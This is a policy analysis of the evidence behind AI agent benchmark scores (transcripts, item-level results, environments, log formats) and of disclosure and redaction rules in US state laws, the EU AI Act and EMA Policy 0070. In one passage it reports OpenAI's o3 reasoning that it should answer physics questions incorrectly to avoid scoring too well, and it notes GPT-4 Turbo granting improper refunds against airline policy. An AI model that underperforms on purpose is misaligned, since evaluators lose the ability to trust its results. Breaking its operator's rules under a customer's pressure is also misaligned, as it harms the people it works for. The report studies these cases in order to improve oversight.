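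The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grading. After the researchers removed all 25 tasks, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

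These figures imply that the removed tasks had an average pass^5 of 1.6%, since (50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) / 25 = 1.6%. That fits the explanation that the tasks were close to impossible as written. However, the researchers looked for faults in the tasks with the most failures, and their rubric excluded any run that the grader had marked as a pass. Their review could therefore find scores that were too low but was not designed to find scores that were too high. Checking the passes in the same way might lower the 40.0%.

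The list of faulty tasks has some independent support. A team at Amazon had already examined the same test, but Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. Amazon's team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The two groups therefore agreed that at least 40% of the test was faulty, and disagreed about nine tasks.

In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, even though their pass^5 scores were roughly equal.

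### Transcripts plus the environment

A transcript contains a tool's replies but not the code that produced them. In one airline task, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed only the price. In two others, the grader rejected correct actions because of a type error, in which the program mishandled the format of the data. A careful reader of the transcripts might suspect such faults, but confirming them requires the tool's code, the database or the grader.

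Grading errors of this kind can be large. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

With the environment, an outsider can also rerun the grader on the stored submissions or rerun the whole test with the model. Regrading is cheaper and does not require access to the model, but it does require the files and databases as the agent left them. For the university group's 3,000 runs, that means saving the changes each run made as well as the 200 GB of starting files.

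Some environments cannot be archived. Online Mind2Web tests agents on live websites, and more than half of its tasks changed in some way within a year. An evaluator could save the pages each agent visited, but not the pages it might have visited in another run.

Publishing the environment also raises the risk of contamination, because it usually includes the tasks and often the answers.

### Objections to relying on logs

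Building better tests may not remove the need for evidence beyond the scores. Kirgis and colleagues accept that, in theory, a sound test's scores need no further support, but they doubt that anyone can foresee every shortcut an agent might find, especially as tasks get longer. τ-Bench Airline supports their view. It was widely used, but about half its tasks had faults, and the scores alone did not reveal which ones.

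Others argue that only outcomes matter, because an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has still completed the task, and evaluators can test safety or reliability separately. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copies an answer from a public dataset will fail when nobody has published the answer. Their reply seems right for claims about ability. It has less force when the test closely matches the job, because a shortcut that works in the test may also work in practice.

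The most practical objection is that reading logs is expensive and error-prone. Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts by hand, so evaluators use language models as judges, and someone then has to check the judges. The same money could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still be a competent judge. They also argue that a judge reads the transcript only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing history again at every step.

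The researchers' own figures suggest that AI judges are useful for narrowing the search for faulty tasks but not for the final decision. The researchers had identified 25 faulty tasks by hand. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. That left 12 false alarms from GPT-5 and 9 from Claude. Someone still had to check each flag, which is feasible for 50 tasks but much harder for several thousand.

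The time it takes to read the files is less of a problem for a disclosure rule than for evaluators, because the rule requires their release and outsiders can decide whether a particular result is worth checking.

### Evidence that an evaluator may not have

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and this can be the only sign of what a model was trying to do. Kirgis and colleagues describe an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly, because doing too well would count against it. Without that reasoning, the wrong answers would have looked like a lack of knowledge. But some vendors give customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so an independent tester's transcript may lack the most revealing part.

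Once a vendor withdraws a model, outsiders can still read the transcripts and regrade the submissions, but they cannot rerun the test on it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers also replace a model without notice and keep its name. Intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, can serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. If a rerun gives a different score, the original might have been wrong or the model might have changed. By contrast, Zhao's CatchBench rerun matched the earlier output exactly. The part that was rerun works offline in about a second, and the repository fixes the version of every piece of software it uses.

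A model used as a grader adds errors to the result. Suppose it passes 95% of good submissions but also 10% of bad ones. If the true success rate is 30%, the reported rate will be 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 10% = 35.5%. An outsider needs the submissions to detect and correct this error. People can regrade a random sample of them to estimate the grader's two error rates, and from those the outsider can estimate the true success rate. If the grader is a commercial model that its vendor later retires, the stored decisions are the only record of how it graded.

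### Log formats and shared schemas

An Inspect log file contains enough for an outsider to recalculate the score and read each run. It does not include the full environment, such as the software the agent used, or any reasoning the vendor withheld.

Other testing frameworks use different formats, and so do analysis tools such as Docent. Kirgis and colleagues think this variety is useful for now, because it keeps the field from settling too early on a poor format, but they want logs to move easily between tools. The *Every Eval Ever* project from Batzner and colleagues aims to make results easier to move too, with converters for Inspect, HELM and a third popular framework. Each record has fields for the model, how the evaluators accessed it, the settings, and what the score means, including whether higher is better.

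The project never edits a record after accepting it. If two groups publish conflicting scores, it keeps both, and it handles errors by adding corrections or retractions. Its support is weaker for tests with images or sound, human preference ratings and tests with several agents.

Because most of its fields are optional, the collection also shows what evaluators leave out. Batzner and colleagues sorted the sources of their results into 31 formats and calculated how often each field was filled in, giving every format equal weight. The model's name was always included. The number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate appeared in 30% of cases, the platform that served the model in 27%, and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, in 23%. When every row is weighted equally instead, 98% of rows do not identify the platform. A schema gives evaluators a place to record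 these details, but it cannot recover any they leave out.

An outsider comparing two scores on the same question needs to know whether the models received the same text, because testing software often adds instructions or examples. The OpenEval repository, from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, separates the original question from the text the model received.

### Reporting standards and official guidance

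Reporting standards list what a written report should explain, whereas formats organise data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the reports that companies publish with new models, covering tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The checklist drew on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

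STREAM asks evaluation reports to give the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty. If a model did the grading, the report should identify it, describe the process and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. STREAM also asks reports to state what result would have changed the company's conclusion and how much time staff had to interpret the results before release.

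Details like these matter because companies sometimes alter well-known tests. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues say such changes can improve a test, but readers cannot follow them without good documentation.

STREAM asks for only one example question and response, and does not require item-level results or transcripts. A company could therefore meet every requirement and still leave outsiders unable to recalculate its score. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard concerns the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. When details are too dangerous to publish, they recommend that the company give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio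 benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three company reports from spring 2025. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison describes earlier practice, not compliance.

NIST issued three relevant drafts in 2026. Comments on the January draft, about automated benchmark evaluations, closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings from its researchers' own work on agent reliability.

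*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a July draft, offers templates for describing AI to the public. According to Zhao, the templates cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work. A developer who filled them in would have no set place to describe the controls around an agent, such as a step where a person approves its actions. NIST accepted input on the draft until 16 September, ahead of a revision that may be the last.

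The August draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comments closed on 6 October. Zhao looked at current drafts from several standards bodies, including the two later NIST drafts, and found that none specifies which records would settle a particular claim.

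A separate NIST publication recommends generalized linear mixed models, a statistical technique, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. If specified correctly, these models can measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than simpler methods can. Fitting one to a benchmark normally requires the result on each question, so anyone checking the analysis would need those item-level results.

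ISED's guidance is broader than STREAM and applies to any evaluator. It asks for the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. For model graders, it also asks for the prompt, the version and how far people checked the grader's decisions. It doesn't mention transcripts or logs. The network's longer guide, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), asks evaluators to keep logs, but it excludes tests in which people try to break a model's safeguards.

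The table compares four of these formats and standards by the evidence an outsider would have if an evaluator followed each one and published the result.

| Format or standard | Average score | Item-level results | Transcripts | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log file | Yes | Yes | Yes, except what the vendor withholds | No |
| *Every Eval Ever* | Yes | Optional | Optional | Settings only |
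| STREAM | Yes | No | One example response | No |
| ISED guidance | Yes | No | No | Description only |

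## What current AI laws require developers to publish

The large frontier developer in the example has no grant, so any legal duty to publish comes mainly from the AI laws. California, New York and Illinois require such a company to publish summaries of some safety assessments when it releases a model. The European Union requires it to send a longer report to regulators and, in some cases, to publish a shorter one. None of these four jurisdictions requires a developer to publish item-level results or transcripts.

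### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above a computing threshold, and classes those with more than $500 million in revenue as large frontier developers. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million.

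Both must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving third parties access mainly so they can develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

A frontier developer below the revenue line has to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. It need not mention evaluations. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

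- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps it took to follow the framework.

The framework is a separate public document describing how the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against them and responds. "Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A test of how well a model handles airline bookings would almost certainly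 fall outside this definition.

SB 53 largely lets the developer decide which tests belong to an assessment, how much change to a model counts as substantial, and how much to put in a summary. The developer sets the first two in its framework. The law doesn't define "summary" or require one to include the number of runs, a success rate or a measure of uncertainty. A company could argue that "the model stayed below our threshold for cyberattacks" summarises a result. The state could answer that the law also asks for a summary of the assessment, so the company must at least describe what it tested.

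The summaries carry some legal risk for the company, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An official would still need the underlying records to prove that a summary was false.

California does not require companies to publish reports on models they use only internally. A large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment of these models, normally every three months. The Legislature exempted these summaries from public records requests.

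### New York's two versions

New York first adopted a stronger rule about test records and then removed it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a copy of the bill in an online archive of AI laws, contains the original wording. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to record the specific tests and results used in its safety assessments, with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

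This was a duty to keep records, the fourth level of openness. The developer had to publish its safety protocol, with redactions, and show officials a fuller copy on request, but the text gave neither officials nor the public an express right to the test records. It is also unclear whether the duty covered transcripts. Someone repeating the 200-task test would need the tasks, scaffold, settings and grader, but not the transcripts of earlier runs. "Test results" might have meant the outcome of every run or only the averages.

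In 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the entire article and replaced it with one that does not require developers to record tests for replication. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law but objected at the time that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes aligned New York's law with California's.

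According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026. The original version was due to take effect 90 days after signing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it as in force from 19 March. If so, the duty to record tests existed for eight days before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027. Only the amended text will apply from then.

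The new version's definitions of frontier developer and large frontier developer match California's, as do the trigger and the four summaries. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It requires slightly more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The original version counted a company's use of a model as deployment, apart from uses such as training and evaluation. The new version counts only making the model available to a third party, which narrows the law considerably because heavy internal use no longer triggers publication.

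Some critics wanted the state to require outside checks of the assessments. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the law leaves outside involvement almost entirely to the developer. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would require a yearly report from an outside verifier, who would publish a summary. The bill would not make the underlying test records public.

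### Illinois and machine-readable summaries

Illinois copied most of California's publication duties in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It also requires large frontier developers to provide the four summaries "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims".

The Act's requirements start in stages. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, listing details such as their owners and contacts. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor each year. The duty to publish a transparency report has no separate start date, so it begins when the Act takes effect. By default, an Illinois bill that passes before June and names no effective date takes effect on the following 1 January. A bill passed in spring 2026 would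 therefore take effect on 1 January 2027.

That order leaves a gap in 2027, when a company without a framework could claim that it had nothing to summarise. The summaries cover assessments conducted under the company's framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This matters little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

Illinois's format requirement applies even to companies that publish their summaries inside a longer document. Like California, Illinois lets a developer put the required information in a system card, the report a company issues about a new model. But doing so satisfies only the paragraphs on content, so a system card published as a PDF would probably need an accompanying data file.

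Suppose the developer runs the 20 software attack tasks five times each on one model, and 40 of the 100 runs succeed. Its framework sets a threshold of 50%. A file might give the model version, the number of tasks and runs, the 40 successes and the threshold. A program could then check that:

- 40 out of 100 matches the 40% in the system card
- the rate is below the company's published threshold
- the company tested the model version it released
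- the rate has risen or fallen since the previous release, if the test stayed the same.

If several companies used the same fields, the program could collect their results and show which companies had left something out.

None of this would reveal whether the 40% was right. If the grader had wrongly rejected 12 attacks that worked, the true success rate would be 52%, above the threshold, and the file would still pass every check. It would also pass if the company had rerun crashed attempts or left out a second test with a worse result. A machine-readable summary lets outsiders check a company's statements against each other, but they need the records of the runs to check those statements against what the model did.

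The Act does not specify a file format or fields, so a company could put one sentence in a data file and claim to have complied. However, the Illinois General Assembly did state that the requirement is meant to facilitate verification, and the attorney general could argue that a file with no checkable claim does not serve that purpose. An existing format, such as that of the *Every Eval Ever* project, would specify the fields, but a company could still leave out individual scores.

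### The EU's reports to regulators

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

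Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Act exempts some open-source models from this requirement, but not those with systemic risk. The only document that Article 53 requires every provider to publish is a summary of the content used for training. Evaluation results therefore go to officials, which is the third level of openness.

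A separate Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to giving the AI Office a model report when they put such a model on the EU market. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations and explains how the company ran and scored them. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can be full agent transcripts, and the AI Office can ask for more. No other law covered here has a comparable commitment to hand over raw evaluation records.

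Signatories publish only a summarised version of the report, and only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A company could therefore conclude that a particular model needs no public summary. When signatories do publish one, they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| Law | Who must report on evaluations | What triggers publication | Evaluation material for the public | Evaluation material for officials | Start |
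|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Summaries of assessments of internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, in machine-readable form | Summaries of assessments of internal use, and audit reports | Staged, from 2027 to 2028 |
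| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Placing the model on the EU market | A summarised report, where necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | A full report with at least five samples per evaluation | August 2025 |

### The 200-task example

Suppose the developer releases two of the three models it tested and keeps the third for its own staff. Suppose also that its framework counts only the 20 software attack tasks as part of a catastrophic risk assessment.

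In the three American states, the public would then get one summary for each released model. Each summary would cover 100 runs, so together they would cover 200 of the 3,000 transcripts, or about 7%. The company would not have to publish those transcripts, the item-level results or the environment files, or report anything about the other 180 tasks. It would send the summary for the third model to state officials in confidence.

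If the company had signed the EU code and sold both models in Europe, the AI Office would receive at least five transcripts from the attack tasks for each model. Five are enough to reveal a widespread fault but may miss a less common one. If half of a model's 100 runs had the same problem, five random samples would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them. For the 12 wrongly graded runs in the Illinois example, the chance is only 48%. The AI Office's right to ask for more matters because 20 samples would raise that chance to 94%. A reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake when reading the transcript.

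The university group would have no obligations under any of these laws because it did not train the models it tested. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

### What developers publish in practice

Leading developers were publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any of these laws applied. System cards, which can run to more than a hundred pages, usually give average scores on named tests, compare some scores with those of earlier models or human experts, and report whether the company thinks the model crossed a threshold. Many also include short extracts from individual runs as examples of the model's behaviour, but the company chooses them, so they don't show how common that behaviour is.

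Such reports often contain more than SB 53 requires, since a summary without scores could satisfy the law. Most still don't include item-level results. The public logs that Kirgis and colleagues studied came mostly from leaderboards and researchers.

The laws probably change the timing of publication more than its content. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. A large frontier developer that did this under SB 53 would miss the deadline, unless it had already published the required summaries elsewhere. The California Legislature found that reporting by some developers was not "consistent and sufficient". A legal minimum should help with companies that publish nothing, but it does much less for consistency, because two companies can comply with very different summaries.

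### Federal proposals

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094), a U.S. House bill, would create a broader duty. It would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules within a year of enactment, and the rules would take effect 90 days later.

The bill covers any company that provides a foundation model with more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10^26 operations of training. It also covers companies whose foundation models perform at a high level on tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumer protection, civil rights or public health, among other things. Fully open-source models are exempt.

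The bill would require companies to disclose a model's "performance under evaluation" on "public or industry standard benchmarks". It also covers a model's precautions in twelve areas, including medical questions, elections, cybersecurity and hiring, so its scope is much wider than catastrophic risk. The FTC would publish the information on a website in a machine-readable format, and companies would publish a consumer-readable version on their own sites.

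These rules might not cover the 200-task test, since the developer's private test is neither a public benchmark nor an industry standard. For a test that did qualify, the developer would have to report performance, and an average score would probably be enough. The FTC could interpret "performance" more broadly when writing its rules, but the bill does not mention logs or item-level results.

Bipartisan sponsors introduced H.R. 8094 on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that companies wanted a single federal standard and that the White House had proposed overriding state laws. The bill has no clause that overrides them. In August, PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a page on a legislation tracker, still listed the bill with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it was sent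 on introduction. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Other federal proposals are weaker or less advanced. The House Science Committee's June substitute for H.R. 6461 (2026) would create a model documentation template that includes evaluation results, but users could choose which sections to complete. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, and a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn came out as discussion drafts. Blackburn's draft includes a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including testing requirement* (2026), but that would not by itself require developers to publish the results.

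### Whether summaries are enough

Lawmakers have good reasons to ask for summaries. A policymaker or journalist can read a few pages but not 3,000 transcripts. Summaries also take little work to produce, whereas someone would have to check transcripts for licensed material, personal information and dangerous content before releasing them. Some transcripts should not be public at all, such as a record of an agent successfully attacking software that people still use.

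Readability is a reason to require a summary, but not to withhold the files behind it. Cost is a serious problem for a university group, but less so for a company with revenue above $500 million. The security argument applies to only 20 of the 200 tasks.

The main argument against relying on summaries is that the company being checked decides what goes into them. Its framework determines which tests count, and its staff choose the figures and wording. Even an honest company's summary can be wrong, because scores from a faulty test such as τ-Bench Airline carry over the test's errors.

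Publishing item-level results would answer some of this criticism with little extra work, because the grader has already produced them. For one model in the example, they would be a table of 1,000 rows, each with a task number, a run number and a pass or fail. Outsiders could use the table to recheck the score, although they would still need the transcripts to find the 12 grading errors. The table would not reveal any test questions or attack methods, so the usual objections to publishing logs hardly apply. There seems to be little reason for the laws to require only summaries.

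New York may be able to go further without a new law. The New York State Senate authorised the office that will run the RAISE Act to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would support safety and transparency. The office could use this power to propose that developers publish item-level results. A developer might object that the office can only consider such requirements, not impose them, or that the legislature deliberately dropped the earlier duty to record tests in detail.

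## Withholding trade secrets, personal information and third-party material

If New York's office did propose a duty to publish evaluation records, it would also have to decide what developers could withhold. A log can contain a company's unpublished software, a volunteer's keystrokes or test questions that someone else owns. What an evaluator can withhold under an exception depends on who claims it, what test the claim must meet, what reasons the claimant must give, who reviews them, and when the claim ends.

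The table compares these points in the US grant rule, the AI laws of California and Illinois, and Policy 0070 of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. Under Policy 0070, EMA publishes the clinical reports that drug companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine.

| Rule | Who makes the claim | Test | Reasons required | Reviewer | End of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
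| US grant rule | The grantee | The material falls into an excluded category | None | No set process | Publication, for material that a researcher must keep confidential until then |
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The redaction is necessary to protect a listed interest or to obey another law | A description and justification in the published document | No one before publication | None set |
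| EMA Policy 0070 | The drug company | The information is not public, and disclosure may undermine a legitimate economic interest | A specific justification for each redaction | EMA, before publication | None set, but EMA looks again if the company resubmits the document |

### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 and SB 315 let developers redact trade secrets but do not define the term, so a court would probably turn to existing law. Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1839), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. California's general trade secrets statute is similar but leaves out the part about ready discovery, so a trade secret is slightly easier to claim there.

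A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message, may not meet this test. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, so at least some prompts have little value as secrets. Users have also coaxed models into repeating their instructions, so a company that uses a prompt in a public product may struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The company has a stronger claim for a prompt that it used only in internal tests.

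A scaffold is a better candidate for trade secret protection. Small changes to a scaffold can raise an agent's score, as Transluce found, so a competitor could profit from seeing a well-designed one. The developer's scaffold would probably qualify if only staff bound to secrecy can read it, but the university group's would not if the group downloaded it from a public repository. Even where the code is secret, the company could often publish the names of the tools and their outputs, which reveal much less.

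A private test set is also valuable to rivals, who could train a model on it or save the cost of writing their own. Leaks spoil a test for everyone, which is a separate reason for secrecy. But testing another company's model means sending the questions to that company's servers. An evaluator who did this without a contract limiting what the company may do with the questions would have a weaker claim to have protected them.

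A trade secret claim is weakest for a poor score. Publishing the score could lose the company customers, but a competitor cannot use it to build anything. The company could argue that a record of the methods it tried is a trade secret, because knowing what failed saves competitors from repeating the mistake, but a score does not contain that record. An exception for bad results would also defeat SB 53's requirement to summarise results. Developers may still press trade secret claims hard, as xAI has done in its lawsuit over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data.

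### Exclusions in the grant rule

The grant rule in the Code of Federal Regulations excludes from research data not only trade secrets but also "commercial information", material that a researcher must keep confidential until publication, and "similar information which is protected under law". The price the university group paid a vendor could be commercial information even if the group had done little to hide it. A requester might argue that the closing words limit the whole list to information the law protects, but the sentence can be read either way.

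The exclusions are part of the definition of research data, so the group has no duty to list excluded material, explain why it was left out or keep a copy. Someone who receives the files may never learn that anything is missing.

The rule also excludes from the definition any personal information that could identify a particular person in a study. This exclusion covers the records of the twelve volunteers unless the group can make them truly anonymous. Under another paragraph of the rule, agencies are to help grantees offer restricted access to data, so material unsuitable for release through a public records request may still reach other researchers.

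### Redactions under SB 53 and SB 315

The California and Illinois laws use almost identical wording for redactions. A developer may redact the documents it publishes under them where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

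If the developer blacks out two sentences of its system card's description of the scaffold for the 20 software attack tasks, a note such as "two sentences on the design of our testing software, withheld as a trade secret" would probably be enough. "Redacted for confidentiality" would probably be inadequate, because it does not describe the missing text or give one of the permitted grounds.

No official checks the redactions before publication. The attorney general could later argue in court that an over-redacted report does not comply with the law, and the original should still exist because of the five-year rule. Neither law requires the developer to restore the text once the reason for secrecy has gone, so the two sentences could stay hidden long after the company has stopped using the scaffold.

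The redaction clauses probably matter little for now, because developers can usually leave information out of a summary without the explanation that a redaction requires. The clauses would matter much more if a law required developers to publish existing records such as transcripts.

From 2028, the yearly auditor in Illinois must be able to see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The audit covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, so the auditor could report that a redaction was unjustified. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

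State officials see less of the audit report than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for the full report are entitled only to a version with the permitted redactions. The developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If an auditor criticised the developer's redactions, the developer would initially decide how much of that criticism officials could read.

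### Exemptions from public records requests

The two states also exempt some filings from public records requests. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models, and reports from employees who raise concerns. Illinois exempts these, along with any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold. The Illinois Act gives officials no direct right to an unredacted audit report, but the exemption suggests that its drafters thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

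The Illinois exemption for employee reports appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to reports made under Section 30, which covers how the Act relates to other laws, but the protections for employees are in Section 20.

These exemptions cover whole documents, so a requester has no right even to the harmless parts, and the company does not have to claim secrecy or justify it. The California Legislature gave as its reason that the documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety" or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold some passages, but it does not explain why an assessment that found no danger should be entirely exempt.

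California and Illinois will publish some of this information in yearly incident reports, starting in 2027 and 2029 respectively. The reports will combine and anonymise the incidents, so they will not help anyone check a particular test.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Developers also hold other companies' secrets. They sign non-disclosure agreements when they license data or bring in outside testers, and Andrea Martinez argues in a 2025 *American University Business Law Review* article that SB 53 may conflict with these agreements.

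Martinez identifies several gaps. SB 53 protects the developer's trade secrets but doesn't mention those of its suppliers. The power to redact covers only published documents, so it presumably doesn't apply to the risk summaries that developers send to the state. Non-disclosure agreements usually allow disclosures required by law, but some disclosures under SB 53 are optional, so the agreements probably don't allow them. Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation, so it would not cover a routine filing.

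A developer might therefore breach a contract by redacting too little or break the law by redacting too much. It could argue that hiding a supplier's secrets is necessary to comply with federal or state trade secret law, but Martinez says nobody knows which justifications would be enough. She advises companies to list SB 53 disclosures as permitted exceptions in their agreements, and to consider requiring notice to the other party before any disclosure.

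This conflict seems manageable while the law requires only summaries, because a developer can report how a model did on licensed tasks without reproducing them. The conflict would be much harder to avoid if the law required transcripts. Lawmakers should also be careful about accepting contracts as a ground for redaction, because a developer could then exempt any file by signing an agreement to keep it secret. Illinois and California avoid this by referring to "any federal or State law", which most naturally means statutes and other public law.

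### The EU confidentiality rule

The EU protects secrets mainly after officials receive them. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and must protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. The same rules cover documents that providers of general-purpose models hand over.

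The AI Office can therefore receive material that a company would never publish, while Illinois officials get an audit report that the company has already redacted. But the AI Office's duty to delete makes it a poor place to keep evaluation records for later researchers.

### Policy 0070, where a regulator reviews each claim

Policy 0070 publishes far more than the AI laws do, and EMA decides which commercial redactions to allow. The company first proposes its redactions and justifies them. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) and other guidance describe the main steps:

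1. EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish, and the company has 14 days to comment.
2. The company submits those documents with its proposed redactions marked, and fills in a table justifying each commercial one.
3. EMA accepts or rejects each commercial claim. It also comments on how the company has protected patients' identities.
4. The company has seven days to agree to any changes and seven more to make them, according to Certara's *Policy 0070 Guidance Update*, from a firm that sells services to drug companies.
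5. The company submits the final version, and EMA publishes it within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on the medicine.

In its guidance on the policy, the European Medicines Agency (2016) starts from the position that most information in clinical reports is not commercially confidential. It asks companies to mark individual words and figures and discourages proposals to hide whole pages or tables. It rejects a confidentiality claim if the information is already public, has no innovative feature, or is needed for the public to understand the report, or if the justification is insufficient or irrelevant.

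A company that disagrees with the decision can ask the EU's General Court to annul it and to suspend it in the meantime. While the court considers the request for suspension, EMA publishes a version with the disputed passages hidden and replaces it after the ruling. If a company does not submit a complete set of documents, EMA publishes a notice of non-compliance.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the first year of publication. EMA published 3,279 documents from 54 applications, more than 1.3 million pages in all. Companies made 454 claims of commercial confidentiality, and EMA accepted 109 (24%). Commercial redactions appeared on only 134 pages.

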